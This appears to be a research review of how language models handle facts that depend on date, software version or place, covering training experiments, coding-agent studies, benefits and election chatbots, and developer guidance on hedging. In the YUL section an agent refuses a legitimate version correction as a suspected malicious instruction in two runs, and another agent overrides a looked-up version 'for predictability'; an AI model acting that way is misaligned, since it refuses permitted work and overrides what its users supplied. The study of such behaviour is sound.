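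*Do LLMs Fabricate Legal Citations?* (2026) tested three models on data protection law. They gave invented citations in 0 to 8% of answers about the European Union's GDPR and in 38 to 53% of answers about Saudi Arabia's equivalent. The language of the question made little difference. A model that could detect the gaps in its knowledge of Saudi law could have declined or hedged more often. But the study didn't measure the models' confidence, so it may have been low without their answers showing it.

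The drift probe wouldn't fill this gap even if it worked on software and law. It estimates whether the world has changed since the cutoff, but an answer for the wrong version or state can be wrong even if nothing has changed. The advice to use `append` is still correct for pandas 1.5, and knowing how old that advice is doesn't reveal which version the user has. To test self-knowledge here, researchers could adapt FinDendro's paired options and offer "`append` exists in 2.0, and I know this" alongside "`append` exists in 2.0, but I'm guessing".

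### Why general confidence is a poor guide

An assistant that hedges only when it feels unsure will miss many outdated answers, because confidence mostly reflects how well the training text supported the answer at the time. Whether the answer still holds also depends on how much time has passed and how quickly such facts change. Under the constant-rate assumption of Elbadry and colleagues' baseline, the two combine like this:

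```
P(right today) = P(right when knowledge ended) × exp(−r × t)
```

Suppose a model's knowledge ended three years ago and its confidence is well calibrated up to then. It gives two answers, each with 95% confidence. An answer about something that changes every 50 years on average still has an 89% chance of being right, but an answer about who holds a post that changes hands every five years on average has only a 52% chance. No confidence threshold can separate the two answers, because the model's confidence is the same for both.

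Making a model generally more cautious doesn't solve this either. *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know II* tested 14 models on invented names, obscure facts, documents with the answer blacked out, and events after the cutoff. Claude Haiku 4.5 declined or hedged on 86% of the questions, and GPT-4o mini on 27.5%. Models that scored well on events after the cutoff also tended to score well on invented names and obscure facts, with correlations of 0.82 to 0.95. That pattern looks more like a general tendency to hold back than an awareness of dates.

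A model's stated confidence can also refer to something other than its answer. In the same study, models were told to report a confidence of 0 whenever they declined to answer, but they did so after only 7 to 80% of their refusals, depending on the model. Some reported values such as 95%, which probably referred to their confidence that they should decline. A program that read those values as confidence in an answer would have left out the warning when the model had not given one.

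The formula also has to count years from when the model's knowledge of that subject ends. If its knowledge of the five-year post had faded two and a half years before the stated cutoff, as Llama's knowledge of financial facts did, the answer would have a 32% chance of being right, not 52%.

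## Experiments in training models to use dates, versions and places

Models fall back on default answers partly because their training text rarely states which version, date or place it describes. Researchers have tried several kinds of training to fix this. Some methods teach a model to select an answer by the stated condition, while others replace its old answer with a newer one. Suppose a model has learned both the old and the new way to call a function, and gives the old one by default:

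| | User on the old version | User on the new version |
|---|---|---|
| Before training | Right | Wrong |
| After training that replaces the old answer | Wrong | Right |
| After training that teaches selection | Right | Right |

Models trained either way get full marks on a test that covers only the newest version. To tell them apart, a tester has to ask the same question under two conditions and check that the answer changes.

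### Putting the year before the text

The simplest way to teach selection is to write the condition in front of each training document. Dhingra, Cole and colleagues (2021), in *Time-Aware Language Models as Temporal Knowledge Bases*, put prefixes such as "year: 2014" before sentences from news articles published between 2010 and 2018. They trained a model to fill in missing names and dates, then compared it with a model trained on the same text without years and with a set of nine models, one for each year. The scores measure word overlap with the right answer on TempLAMA, their set of dated facts:

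| Training | Parameters | Facts from 2010–2018 | Facts from 2019–2020 |
|---|---|---|---|
| No years | 737 million | 28.1 | 19.8 |
| Year before each text | 737 million | 29.6 | 22.2 |
| One model per year | 6.6 billion | 28.5 | 21.8 |

The year prefix added only 1.5 points for the period covered by the training text. That gain combines the benefit of training with years and the benefit of having the year in the question, because the model trained without years didn't get the year at test time either. When asked which team Cristiano Ronaldo plays for, it had to give the same answer for 2012 and 2019.

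### Country labels in news articles

Mukherjee, Zhu and Anastasopoulos (2026), in *MAPLE*, separated these two effects. They trained models from scratch on English-language news and put three labels before each article, in roughly this form:

```
URL        news.example/jp/article/12345
COUNTRY    Japan
CONTINENT  Asia
```

For each model trained with labels, they trained another with the same architecture on the same news without labels. They trained both kinds on 41.9 billion tokens.

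Their test, LocalNewsQA, has 18,700 multiple-choice questions about 17 countries. Most name the country, but 1,700 don't (for example, "Which agency releases census numbers?"). Each of these comes with two countries that have different right answers. The model gets the question twice, once with each country's labels, and passes only if it gives the right answer a higher probability than the other country's answer both times. A model that always gives the US answer the higher probability therefore scores zero, even though that answer is right for the United States.

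GPT-5.4 wrote the candidate questions, and automatic checks removed those without supporting sources. Human reviewers accepted 46 of a sample of 50 questions that left out the country. They rejected the others mostly because the answer didn't clearly differ between the two countries.

The researchers then crossed the two factors, labels in training and labels in the prompt:

| Labels in training | Labels in the prompt | Switched correctly, 1 billion parameters | Switched correctly, 3 billion parameters |
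|---|---|---|---|
| No | No | 0% | 0% |
| Yes | No | 0% | 0% |
| No | Yes | 6.0% | 21.4% |
| Yes | Yes | 7.8% | 24.1% |

Without labels, the two prompts are identical, so the model can't switch and the score is zero. The last two rows isolate the effect of training. Labels in training added 1.7 points for the smaller model and 2.8 for the larger one, or about 30 and 47 of the 1,700 pairs. Most of the switching came from the prompt, which also named the country in an ordinary sentence. Even the best model failed on about three quarters of the pairs.

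Mukherjee and colleagues conclude that the benefit increases with model size, but the evidence is thin. They trained one model of each kind at each size, so chance differences between training runs could account for some of the gap. They also used different prompts, instructing the larger models to answer for the named country and not a different one, but telling the smaller models only which country the question was about.

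Ordinary training can produce similar behaviour. When the researchers added the labels to prompts for other small open-weight models, the switching rate rose by 2 to 25 points. Qwen2.5 3B gained 25.3 points without special training on the labels. These models differ from MAPLE in many other ways, including how much text they were trained on, so this isn't a controlled comparison. Still, the results suggest that a developer could gain more from better general training than from adding labels.

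The web address was the most useful label, and adding the country or continent to it changed little. About 43% of the addresses contained a country code, and an address also identifies the newspaper. However, this result is about how well the models predicted news text, and the researchers didn't repeat the switching test for each label.

Labels also couldn't make up for missing text. When the researchers left one continent's news out of the training data, the models predicted that news less well, with or without labels. Accuracy also fell as the researchers labeled more of the prompts with incorrect addresses and countries.

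Including web addresses in training text may also help models learn faster. In *Beyond URLs*, Fan, Hashemi and colleagues (2025) trained a 1.5-billion-parameter model with the web address before each document. After 60 billion tokens, it matched the general test scores that a model trained without addresses reached after 100 billion. The researchers left the address blank during testing, so the result doesn't show that the model's answers follow the address.

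### Separate models for separate periods

Another way to keep periods apart is to train a separate model on each. Faro, Fan and colleagues (2025), in *TiMoE*, trained six small models, which they call experts, on web pages collected in successive two-year periods from 2013 to 2024. For a question about 2018, the program leaves out the three later experts and mixes the predictions of the other three:

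```
P(next token) = w1 × P(2013–14 expert)
              + w2 × P(2015–16 expert)
              + w3 × P(2017–18 expert)
```

The weights add up to 1. They can all be equal, or a small network can set them according to the text.

On about 10,000 multiple-choice questions with a stated year, the versions with learned weights scored about 3% higher than ordinary models with 3 billion parameters, although each expert has only 480 million. The paper is inconsistent about which errors became rarer. According to its abstract, the method cut errors that use future knowledge by up to 15%, but the emphasis in its results section is on fewer outdated and irrelevant answers.

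The masking excludes only experts trained on pages from after the date a question concerns, so a question about 2018 can't draw on pages collected in 2023. A question about 2024 still gets predictions from all six experts, including the one trained on pages from 2013, and only the weights can prevent an outdated answer.

Splitting the text also lowered scores on general tests. Across eight of them, the combined experts, each trained on only part of the text, averaged 49.6%, compared with 52.5% for a single model of the same design trained on all of it. The paper's figure of a 5.6% loss is relative to the single model's score.

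The method also depends on accurate dates. Faro and colleagues sorted pages by when a crawler collected them, so a page from 2010 could end up in the 2023 collection. This keeps later knowledge out of the earlier experts but lets old knowledge into the later ones. *Instruction Tuning Chronologically Consistent Language Models* (2025), which presents a series of models with different cutoffs, warns that scanned documents with incorrect dates can give a model information from after its cutoff.

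Dividing software among experts would be harder than dividing time, because a programmer may use an old version of pandas with a new version of PyTorch, and no single expert would fit that combination.

### Moving the default to another year

Other methods change a model's default answer without teaching it to use the date, version or place given in the question. In *Set the Clock*, Zhao, Brumbaugh and colleagues (2024) found that Llama 2's answers best matched the facts of 2019, although its training data ran to September 2022. They fine-tuned the model (trained it further) on up to 5,000 questions that didn't mention a year, each paired with the answer that was correct in the target year.

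The researchers chose questions that the model could already answer correctly in at least some attempts when given the year, so the training was meant more to change which facts the model used than to teach it new ones. Its score on the facts of 2022 rose by up to 62% in relative terms, on questions from different Wikipedia pages. This is good evidence that many of its outdated answers came from selecting the wrong facts rather than from missing knowledge.

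Fine-tuning could also move a model's default year backwards. A model trained on the answers for 2010 scored 2.8 times as high as the original model on facts from that year. But each fine-tuned model has a single default year, and the experiment doesn't show that it can switch when a user asks about another one.

One variant accounted for gaps in the model's knowledge. For each training question, the researchers looked for the most recent year whose answer the model could produce, and trained it to name that year before answering. A user then knows which year the answer assumes, although the model could still name the wrong one.

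### Training on newer text

*Time-Incremental Continued Pretraining of LLMs*, by Öncel, Ali and colleagues (2026), tests a more direct way to update a model, by continuing its original training on web pages collected after its cutoff. The researchers did this with six open-weight models of 1 to 8 billion parameters and tested them on questions about news from before and after their cutoffs. Average scores improved for five of the six on both newer and older events. Scores on general tests hardly changed.

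These averages hide many answers that got worse. The table shows how many true/false answers changed from wrong to right (gained) or from right to wrong (lost), as a share of all questions:

| Model | Newer events, gained | Newer events, lost | Older events, gained | Older events, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 2 7B | 25.3% | 13.1% | 26.0% | 9.3% |
| Gemma 3 1B | 20.6% | 15.6% | 20.7% | 13.1% |
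| Llama 3.1 8B | 16.0% | 14.2% | 8.2% | 8.5% |
| Llama 3.2 1B | 10.7% | 11.8% | 7.7% | 10.2% |

Across 191 comparisons with different models and settings, the models lost roughly 0.6 correct answers for each one they gained. Some of this is probably guessing, since a model that can't tell whether a statement is true can easily change its answer. On multiple-choice questions about newer events, OLMo 2 7B gained 11.8% and lost 6.0%.

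Öncel and colleagues think older knowledge mostly survived because the new collections contain many old pages. Only 30 to 40% of the web addresses had never appeared in an earlier collection, so the training repeated much of what the models had already seen. Old software manuals that stay online could protect knowledge of old versions in the same way. But the study doesn't test the same fact at two dates, so it can't show whether a model still gives the old answer for the old date after learning the new one.

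### Who loses when new knowledge replaces old

Losing that old answer would matter to many users. Cipollone and colleagues found that many GitHub projects depend on library versions well behind the latest release. If an update teaches a model to prefer the newest functions, it may recommend pandas 3.1's `DataFrame.select` to someone who has pandas 1.5, which lacks it. The same training would correct an outdated answer for a user on 3.1.

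Benefit rules raise the same problem. Someone disputing a July 2024 decision about pregnancy coverage in Alaska needs that year's income limit, which was 200% of the poverty line. A model that has replaced it with the 2025 limit of 225% could wrongly suggest that a person with an income at 210% had qualified.

Training on dated text may let a model learn new facts without forgetting old ones. Dhingra and colleagues point out that a model trained without dates can't distinguish new facts from old ones, and tends to forget the old ones if further training contains only new text. When they updated their model using text with year prefixes, it retained facts from earlier years and performed about as well as a model retrained from scratch on all the data. The update took a thirtieth of the training steps.

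### Learning to follow a release note

A developer can also train the model to use a document in the prompt instead of changing its stored facts. For *ReCode*, Wu, Yao and colleagues (2025) built about 2,000 examples from the release notes of libraries such as NumPy, pandas and PyTorch. For each one, GPT-4 wrote the same short program in its old and new forms, and human experts checked both. During training, the model gets the release note, the target version and the old code, and has to write the new code.

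The researchers used reinforcement learning. The model writes eight attempts at each problem, a program scores them, and training makes the higher-scoring ones more likely. The score has two parts:

```
layout:  +1 if the reply follows the required format, otherwise −1
code:    3.5 × similarity − 1.5 if the syntax is valid, otherwise −2
```

Similarity runs from 0 to 1 and is higher when fewer edits would turn the attempt into the reference code. An attempt with valid syntax and a similarity of 0.8 gets 1.3 points for its code. With this partial credit, one of the models improved by 7.4 percentage points on the main test, but by only 1.1 when the reward required an exact match.

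The main test, CodeUpdateArena, uses invented changes to real Python functions and runs the resulting code. The models couldn't have learned these changes beforehand, so the prompt includes the documentation. The researchers also compared reinforcement learning with supervised fine-tuning, which trains a model to reproduce the reference code. The last column shows general programming skill, measured with the test HumanEval+:

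| Model and training | Updated functions | General programming |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Coder 7B, untrained | 67.3% | 84.1% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 69.4% | 70.2% |
| ReCode, best version | 78.7% | 81.7% |
| DeepSeek-Coder 7B, untrained | 59.1% | 71.3% |
| Supervised fine-tuning | 53.4% | 64.0% |
| ReCode, best version | 63.6% | 68.9% |

"Untrained" here means without this extra training. With ReCode, Qwen's 7B model did as well as an ordinary reasoning model with 32 billion parameters, which scored 78.2%. Supervised fine-tuning helped one model slightly and harmed the other, and it reduced both models' general skill more than ReCode did. The test may have put supervised fine-tuning at a disadvantage, because the models practised converting old code but then had to write new functions.

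ReCode teaches a model to use the document it receives, which is a form of selection. But in every training example, the document is correct and the right answer is the newer code. A model could learn to prefer whatever a document recommends, or whatever is newest. The tests include no outdated documents and no users who need to stay on an older version. Ahmed and colleagues found that ordinary models abandoned many correct answers when shown an outdated text, so ReCode should also be tested with such texts.

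### Three ways to adapt a model to installed versions

*Environment-Aware Code Generation* by Wu, Chen and colleagues (2026) presents *VersiBCB*, a benchmark that comes closer to a programmer's situation. Each task lists the exact versions of several installed libraries, and the researchers run the model's code with those versions. In some tasks the model writes a program from a description. In others it adapts a working program to newer or older versions.

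The researchers tried three additions to Llama 3.1 8B:

- **Retrieval** puts documentation or code examples for the relevant versions in the prompt.
- **Version experts** are small sets of extra weights, each trained for a group of library versions. A gate chooses which ones to use.
- **Memory** loads stored results of the model's internal computations on earlier examples, so that it can reuse patterns suited to those versions.

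The published percentages correspond to these numbers of solved tasks:

| Method | Writing code (335 tasks) | Adapting code (334 tasks) | Writing, versions altered (184 tasks) | Adapting, versions altered (215 tasks) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| No addition | 49 | 142 | 27 | 78 |
| Retrieval | 51 | 147 | 30 | 87 |
| Version experts | 50 | 145 | 25 | 73 |
| Memory | 51 | 161 | 30 | 98 |

The differences in the first column, for writing new code, are one or two tasks. Memory did clearly better at adapting existing code, perhaps because the program in the prompt already contains most of the solution and the model only has to change the version-dependent parts.

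For the last two columns, the researchers randomly changed the versions of one or more libraries to create combinations the methods hadn't encountered. They kept only cases where the original solution still worked, so a model could succeed while ignoring the new version numbers. These tasks therefore mainly measure whether unfamiliar versions confuse a model, rather than whether it can select by version. The version experts did slightly worse than no addition. In one failure, the gate chose an expert for version 1.1.3 of the `datasets` library when the user had 1.12.0, and the model wrote arguments that didn't fit.

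The experts did better at avoiding deprecated functions. In 82 tasks where an old function still worked but had a recommended replacement, they adapted 41 programs using only current functions, compared with 35 for the unmodified model. For writing new code, the figures were 22 and 18. These gains are small, but they are the study's best sign that training separate weights for each version can affect which function a model chooses.

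Using a larger model helped more than any of the additions. Without them, Llama 3 70B solved 18.5% of the writing tasks and 57.2% of the adaptation tasks. The best results for the 8B model were 15.2% and 48.2%.

### Larger models

None of these experiments trained a frontier model. MAPLE's largest model has 3 billion parameters, and Mukherjee and colleagues note that models with 70 billion or more were beyond their budget. The ReCode results come from models with 7 billion parameters, and the largest model in the continued-pretraining study has 8 billion.

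Dhingra and colleagues found that year prefixes generally helped larger models more, up to 11 billion parameters. The VersiBCB researchers trained version experts for CodeLlama models of 7, 13 and 34 billion parameters, and the two larger models scored higher than the 7B one. But they didn't compare the larger models with models of the same size without experts, so the higher scores could simply mean that larger models write better code.

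The effect of labels on a current assistant is hard to predict. A stronger model may use them better, but it may also have less to gain because it has learned more of the same connections from ordinary text. Some assistants already needed only an "as of" date to get the Vietnamese addresses right.

Mukherjee and colleagues suggest applying their crossed design to publication dates. The design could also work for software, because the address or heading of a manual page often includes the version. Researchers could train two models on the same manuals, one with those version labels and one without, and give both models the version in the prompt. They could then ask whether `append` works in version 1.5 and in version 2.0, and count how often each model's answer changes correctly.

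## Evidence from everyday requests and deployed systems

In most of the tests described so far, the prompt specifies the version, date or place. People asking for help often leave this out, so the assistant has to choose. Someone who wants a script to download web pages may not know which library it will use, let alone which release.

### Versions that models choose

In *Correct Code, Vulnerable Dependencies*, Wang, Wu and colleagues (2026) tested ten models on PinTrace, a set of 1,000 Python questions from the forum Stack Overflow that covers 267 libraries. The models had no tools, so any version they named came from their weights.

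The researchers used two prompts. One asked for a version in a comment after each import, as in `import requests  # version==2.31.0`. The other asked for a requirements file, which lists the libraries a program needs and usually their versions. The last two columns below come from the answers with comments:

| Model | Versions named in comments | Versions named in the file | Tasks with a known vulnerability | Code compatible with its libraries |
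|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 95% | 6% | 46% | 63% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 88% | 15% | 51% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 91% | 8% | 51% | 51% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 70% | 51% | 54% | 38% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 72% | 46% | 56% | 42% |
| Qwen3.5 397B | 94% | 40% | 50% | 46% |
| Qwen3 235B | 62% | 43% | 52% | 34% |
| Qwen3 30B | 27% | 59% | 37% | 45% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 91% | 19% | 52% | 20% |
| Llama 4 Scout | 58% | 8% | 52% | 25% |

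Both prompts asked for versions, so neither shows how often models name one unprompted. *A Study of Library Usage in Agent-Authored Pull Requests* (Twist and Zhang, 2025) examined 26,760 code changes that agents had proposed to real projects. Only 1.3% added a new library, and 75% of those specified a version. Leaving out the version is also risky, because the installer then usually picks the newest release. For example, if the code calls `append` and the requirements file lists only `pandas`, the installer will pick a release without that method.

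The models in PinTrace tended to choose the same old releases. Three quarters of the comments on `requests`, a library for fetching web pages, named version 2.31.0. The median version that GPT-5.4 named was released about 16 months before the model's training cutoff. Across the ten models this lag ranged from 9 to 31 months, but both extremes are unreliable because the researchers got those two cutoffs by asking the models themselves. About 11% of all library uses had a version that isn't on the Python Package Index, such as 4.8.0 of `opencv-python`, whose real releases have four-part numbers like 4.8.0.74.

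The vulnerability figures need a correction because, when a model named no version, the researchers filled in the newest release as of February 2026 and counted that release's vulnerabilities too. That probably explains why the most common "vulnerable choice" of all ten models is Django 6.0.1, although the 6.0 series came out only in December 2025, after nine of the ten models' training cutoffs. GPT-5.4's requirements files named almost no versions, yet 28% of those tasks had a known vulnerability. Counting the versions in its comments raised this to 46%, so its own choices account for about 18 points. The sample also includes only libraries with at least one recorded vulnerability, and a program may never use the vulnerable part of a library.

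Code counted as compatible if its libraries installed together on Python 3.12 and if a type checker, which compares the code with the installed libraries, found no errors. Most failures happened during installation. On a second set of tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.6's answers were compatible in 88% of cases on Python 3.10 but 22% on Python 3.12, partly because older releases rely on a module that 3.12 removed. The model often chose library releases that suited an earlier Python. Not every failure was a version error, since Sonnet's code had invalid syntax in 126 of the 1,000 main tasks.

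### Supplying the version numbers

Wang and colleagues tried to reduce these errors in three ways. They told models to avoid versions with known vulnerabilities, or gave them a list of specific versions to use, choosing the newest release without known vulnerabilities where one existed. In the third condition, they added descriptions of relevant functions to that list. Results for the first two were:

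| Model | Vulnerable tasks, no help | With instruction | With version list | Tests passed, no help | With instruction | With version list |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 46% | 44% | 11% | 49% | 47% | 47% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 51% | 55% | 15% | 7% | 24% | 46% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 51% | 52% | 16% | 18% | 24% | 52% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 56% | 55% | 22% | 14% | 29% | 42% |

The instruction barely changed the vulnerability figures, but it helped several models write code that ran. The list helped much more with both, though some vulnerabilities remained because the models added libraries that weren't on it. Adding the function descriptions made little further difference.

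GPT-5.4's versions already installed in most cases, so its test results didn't improve. The other three models in the table did improve, which suggests that bad version choices had been blocking otherwise usable code. In a smaller experiment that supports this, the researchers took tasks that had failed at installation and swapped in a neighbouring release without changing the code. This fixed the installation in 17 to 55% of the tasks, depending on the model.

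Agents working on real projects seem to do better. *Towards a Benchmark for Dependency Decision-Making* (Singla, Çakar and colleagues, 2026) studied 117,062 changes to the libraries that projects use, some made by agents and some by people. Agents chose a version with an already known vulnerability 2.46% of the time. This rate isn't directly comparable with PinTrace's, because PinTrace chose libraries that had vulnerabilities and checked versions against later records.

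### Do coding agents look up the version?

An agent can look up a library's newest release in a package registry, the public index of a programming language's libraries. *YUL* (Sharma, Reyes and Monperrus, 2026) recorded when agents did this. Claude Code, running Claude Opus 5.5, and OpenCode, running DeepSeek V4.1 Flash, each did 60 tasks three times. The tasks called for a library without naming one.

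Opus specified something other than the newest release in 29% of the runs that used the expected library, and DeepSeek in 39%. Many of these runs involved GitHub Actions, a service that runs automated jobs for software projects. Both agents wrote old version tags from memory in all 30 of their GitHub Actions runs, such as `actions/checkout@v4` when the newest release was 7.0.1. Without those runs, the rates are 10% for Opus and 22% for DeepSeek.

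The available tools made a large difference. In Python and JavaScript projects, neither agent chose an outdated version, mainly because they used install commands that fetch the newest release. For Java libraries, Opus checked the registry in 24 of 30 runs and DeepSeek in 14 of 30. Opus chose an outdated version in 6 of its 30 runs and DeepSeek in 19.

The transcripts also make it possible to trace individual errors:

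- **Memory.** DeepSeek wrote version 5.11.4 of the testing library JUnit in three runs without looking it up. The newest was 6.1.3.
- **An outdated source.** DeepSeek twice searched an index that hadn't kept up with new releases, and used what it found.
- **Overriding the source.** DeepSeek found that the newest MySQL connector was 26.7.0, the first under a new numbering scheme, but chose 9.7.0 "for predictability".

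An older version is sometimes the right choice. Both agents usually chose an old release of the Kotlin language for a project that had to run on Java 7, which newer releases don't support. The study still counts these choices as "stale" because it compares them with the newest release, not with what the project needs.

YUL is a program that blocks any version choice excluding the newest release and gives the agent the version to use. It corrected 39 of 42 outdated runs by Opus and 52 of 54 by DeepSeek. But it would also reject `pandas<3` for a user whose code needs pandas 2. DeepSeek flagged the correction as a possible malicious instruction in 11 runs, in one case because "v7 doesn't exist". It usually accepted the version after checking, but refused in two runs. Opus raised no such doubts, and its system prompt instructs it to treat these messages as coming from the user.

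Checking the installed library is a different step from finding the newest release. In *Update from Hell*, Luo, He and colleagues (2026) gave agents 203 real projects and asked them to upgrade a library and fix whatever broke. Agents using GPT-5.5 inspected the library's local code or interface in 151 to 178 projects, depending on the coding tool, but consulted documentation in only 18 to 97. Agents using Gemini 3.5 Flash inspected the library in 77 to 135.

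More inspection didn't lead to more solved tasks. GPT-5.5 inspected the library most often in Claude Code but solved only 70 tasks there, compared with 100 in Copilot CLI, where it inspected the library least often. The most common fault was an incomplete upgrade. In one project, a new version of a GitLab library used a larger number type for identifiers. The agents changed the code that called the library but didn't change a helper function that converted the identifiers back to the old type.

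Sonnet 4.6 never used its search tool in LibEvoBench, and GitChameleon's agents gained little from search unless they could also run code. The agents in both studies knew that the task concerned a version change. Neither study measured how often an agent checks the installed version before an ordinary coding task.

### Selecting the rule that applies

Staff at Chinese public-service counters have a similar problem with official documents. Two notices may have almost the same wording, although one has expired or applies to a neighbouring city. Wang, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *Version- and Scope-Aware Question Answering over Normative Documents*, describe a commercial system, DeepKnown, that stores this information separately from the text. An invented record in the same style might look like this:

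```
title        Housing support for graduates
issuer       City A
in force     1 March 2023 to 31 May 2025
replaced by  City A, notice 12 of 2024
applies to   City A; full-time employees
```

A model extracts these details when a document enters the system, and people review them. The system then answers a question in four steps:

1. It removes documents that are no longer in force or don't cover the place, person and date in question.
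2. It ranks the remaining passages by relevance.
3. If too little is left, it relaxes the filters one at a time in a fixed order.
4. It answers only if the evidence meets the question's conditions, with a link to the clause behind each claim. Otherwise it states what information is missing.

Filtering before ranking prevents an expired notice from ranking first just because its wording fits the question better. But a wrong date in the record can remove the right document, so DeepKnown filters only by details it extracted with high confidence and uses the rest just to adjust the ranking. Separate fields also make updates easier, because when a new notice replaces an old one, the system changes one link instead of reprocessing the old text.

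Wang and colleagues compared DeepKnown with Google's Gemini File Search on 200 questions, using about 73,000 documents. They didn't add any rules about versions or places to Google's service. DeepKnown scored 97.7 out of 100 and Google's service scored 88.1. Both gave some wrong or incomplete answers, but Google's service scored zero on 15 questions and DeepKnown on none.

Eight of those zeros were empty replies or answers without a citation, and they account for up to 4 points of the 9.6-point gap. In the other seven, the service cited documents but gave a wrong answer. In one, it put a district's allowance for certain doctoral graduates at 80,000 yuan instead of 200,000. The published results don't show whether that figure came from an old rule, another district or a misreading. The two systems also used different models and search methods, so the filters may explain only part of the gap.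 Running DeepKnown without its filters would measure their effect.

The company that sells DeepKnown ran the evaluation. All 200 questions had a source document that at least partly answered them, so the test provides little evidence about whether the system declines to answer when no valid rule exists. DeepKnown had 1,126 registered users in September 2026 and handled about 100,000 calls per workday by April, but those figures don't measure its accuracy.

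### Advice on food benefits

*Public Benefits Bench* (2026), from the AI testing company Vals AI, tests models on questions about SNAP, the US food-assistance programme. States run the programme and set some of its rules. The benchmark has 459 questions, 230 of them in the published test. Each question has an expert-checked list of about seven points that a good answer should cover, and a model's score is the share of points it gets right.

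In June 2026, Vals AI tested 12 models with and without web search, in a single reply and in a conversation with a simulated client:

| | Without search | With search |
|---|---|---|
| Single reply | 28.2% | 32.7% |
| Conversation | 52.7% | 58.4% |

Claude Opus 4.8 did best with both, at 68.1%. By October, Claude Opus 5 had reached 76.9%. More searching didn't reliably help. Kimi K2.6 averaged 58 searches per question and scored 56.6%, while Opus 4.8 averaged 19.

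Vals AI attributes the large gain from conversation to the models' follow-up questions, which can reveal details such as income or household size. But the simulated client also asks questions, which can lead a model to cover more of the expected points. In the published example, the client's instructions even include the correct rule. The gain therefore doesn't measure how much better the models became at finding out which rule applied.

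That example is about how long unused benefits stay on a card in Missouri. Federal rules let states count 274 days from the household's last use of the account or from the date of each payment. The assistant couldn't determine which method Missouri uses, partly because the state's internal policy memos require a password. It explained both methods and recommended spending each payment within nine months, which is safe under either method. The expected answer was that Missouri counts from the payment date, and the reply met three of the five criteria.

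According to Vals AI, models struggled most with local office procedures, recent changes in the law and questions that combine several rules. The evidence on recent changes is limited. A 2025 law changed the rules on both immigration status and work requirements, but models averaged 51.7% on the six questions about citizenship and immigration status and 59.6% on the 33 about work requirements, slightly above the overall score. Models did about equally well on states that run SNAP centrally and those that leave it to counties. The scores don't separate errors involving outdated rules, other states' rules and missing details, so they can't show how common each one is.

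### Incidents with an uncertain cause

Reports of chatbots giving the public bad advice rarely establish where the error came from. In a 2024 test described in PBS's *Chatbot info on U.S. elections is inaccurate, misleading*, four of five chatbots wrongly said that voter registration in Nevada would close weeks before election day. Nevada has allowed people to register on election day since 2019. The chatbots may have given Nevada's old rule or another state's current one, and the error could have come from the models' weights or from an outdated web page.

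*Chatbots and the Ballot Box US elections* (2026), by ISD, a research organisation that studies online disinformation, classed 6% of replies to general questions in English as outdated and another 6% as inaccurate. Two replies from Meta's Muse Spark model gave election day as 4 November 2026, one day late. The 2025 elections were on 4 November, so the model may have combined the 2025 day with the 2026 year, but the error could also be a simple slip.

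More recent results are better in some places. CyberScoop reports that the error rates of two models fell to zero in 2026 tests in Arizona, Pennsylvania and Michigan, though ChatGPT's lists of candidates for governor were incomplete 88.9% of the time. The States United Democracy Center studied almost 1,000 replies and found that assistants linked to the state's official election website less than half the time, so users often couldn't easily check an answer.

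Court records also may not make clear whether anyone used AI. The French lawyer Damien Charlotin keeps a database of suspected AI errors in court cases, with a category for repealed law. One entry is *Lewis v. Eagle County*, a Colorado case from November 2025 in which a lawyer had to pay $28,000 in fines and costs. The database lists one use of repealed law, along with four invented and four misrepresented cases, but marks the use of AI only as "implied". Lawyers also cited repealed laws before chatbots existed, so this entry isn't a confirmed case of outdated AI advice.

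## When to hedge, and how to train and score it

When an assistant isn't sure an answer fits the user's version, date or place, it can hedge, ask a question, look the fact up or decline to answer. OpenAI and Anthropic have both published guidance on how their models should handle this uncertainty.

### What developers ask of their models

OpenAI's guidance is in the Model Spec, its public description of how its models should behave. The current version, published on 29 October 2026 with *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI*, groups the rules under five values. One is honesty and transparency, which Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026) describes as being truthful about what the model knows, does and is uncertain about.

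OpenAI's *Model Release Notes* (2026) records that an August update had already added a section called "Be clear about capabilities and limits" and clarified how models should handle false or unsupported premises. This matters for questions about software versions because some, such as "What arguments does `append` take in pandas 2.0?", have a false premise.

*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec*, by the blogger Zvi Mowshowitz (2026), compares the October text with the previous version. In his summary, a model should cover several readings of an ambiguous question if it can, and ask for clarification as needed. It should also use what it remembers about a user, but without overgeneralising or overriding the details of a request. A remembered version number can go out of date, since someone who had pandas 1.5 in March may have upgraded by November. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples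 have obvious answers and so give little guidance for difficult cases.

The first Model Spec, from May 2024, was more concrete. It ranked the possible outcomes of a factual question from best to worst:

1. a confident right answer
2. a hedged right answer
3. no answer
4. a hedged wrong answer
5. a confident wrong answer

This ranking places a hedged answer below an unhedged one when the answer is right, and above it when the answer is wrong. The ranking doesn't measure how much better one outcome is than the next, so it can't determine how confident a model should be before it drops the hedge.

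In its constitution for Claude, published in January 2026, Anthropic asks the model to be calibrated and open about its confidence, and lists needless caveats among the faults of an overcautious assistant.

Anthropic publishes the system prompts of its Claude apps. Those for the Claude 4 models of 2025 gave the reliable knowledge cutoff and told the model to answer as a well-informed person from that month would when talking to someone today, and to mention the cutoff only when relevant. Later prompts, for models with web search, told the model to search without asking permission for anything that might have changed, with deaths, elections and office-holders as examples. A question about a pandas method or a state's income limit doesn't look like news, so a model could follow those examples closely and still answer it from memory.

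All these documents describe intended behaviour. KIberblick's *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern* (2026), an article on a German AI site, quotes OpenAI's admission that production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". *Introducing Model Spec Evals* (Guo and Wolfe, 2026) presents OpenAI's evaluations of how well its models follow the Spec.

### Five replies to the same question

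Suppose a user asks, "Can I add a row with `append`?", and doesn't mention a pandas version. An assistant could reply in any of these ways:

| Kind of reply | Example | What the user learns |
|---|---|---|
| Cutoff disclaimer | "My training data ends in June 2026, so this may be out of date." | Nothing about `append` |
| Hedge naming the version | "Yes before pandas 2.0. From 2.0 on, use `concat`." | The answer for either version |
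| Question | "Which version of pandas do you have?" | Nothing until the next reply |
| Lookup | The assistant checks the installed version, then answers for it. | The answer for their computer |
| Abstention | "I don't know whether your version has `append`." | That they need another source |

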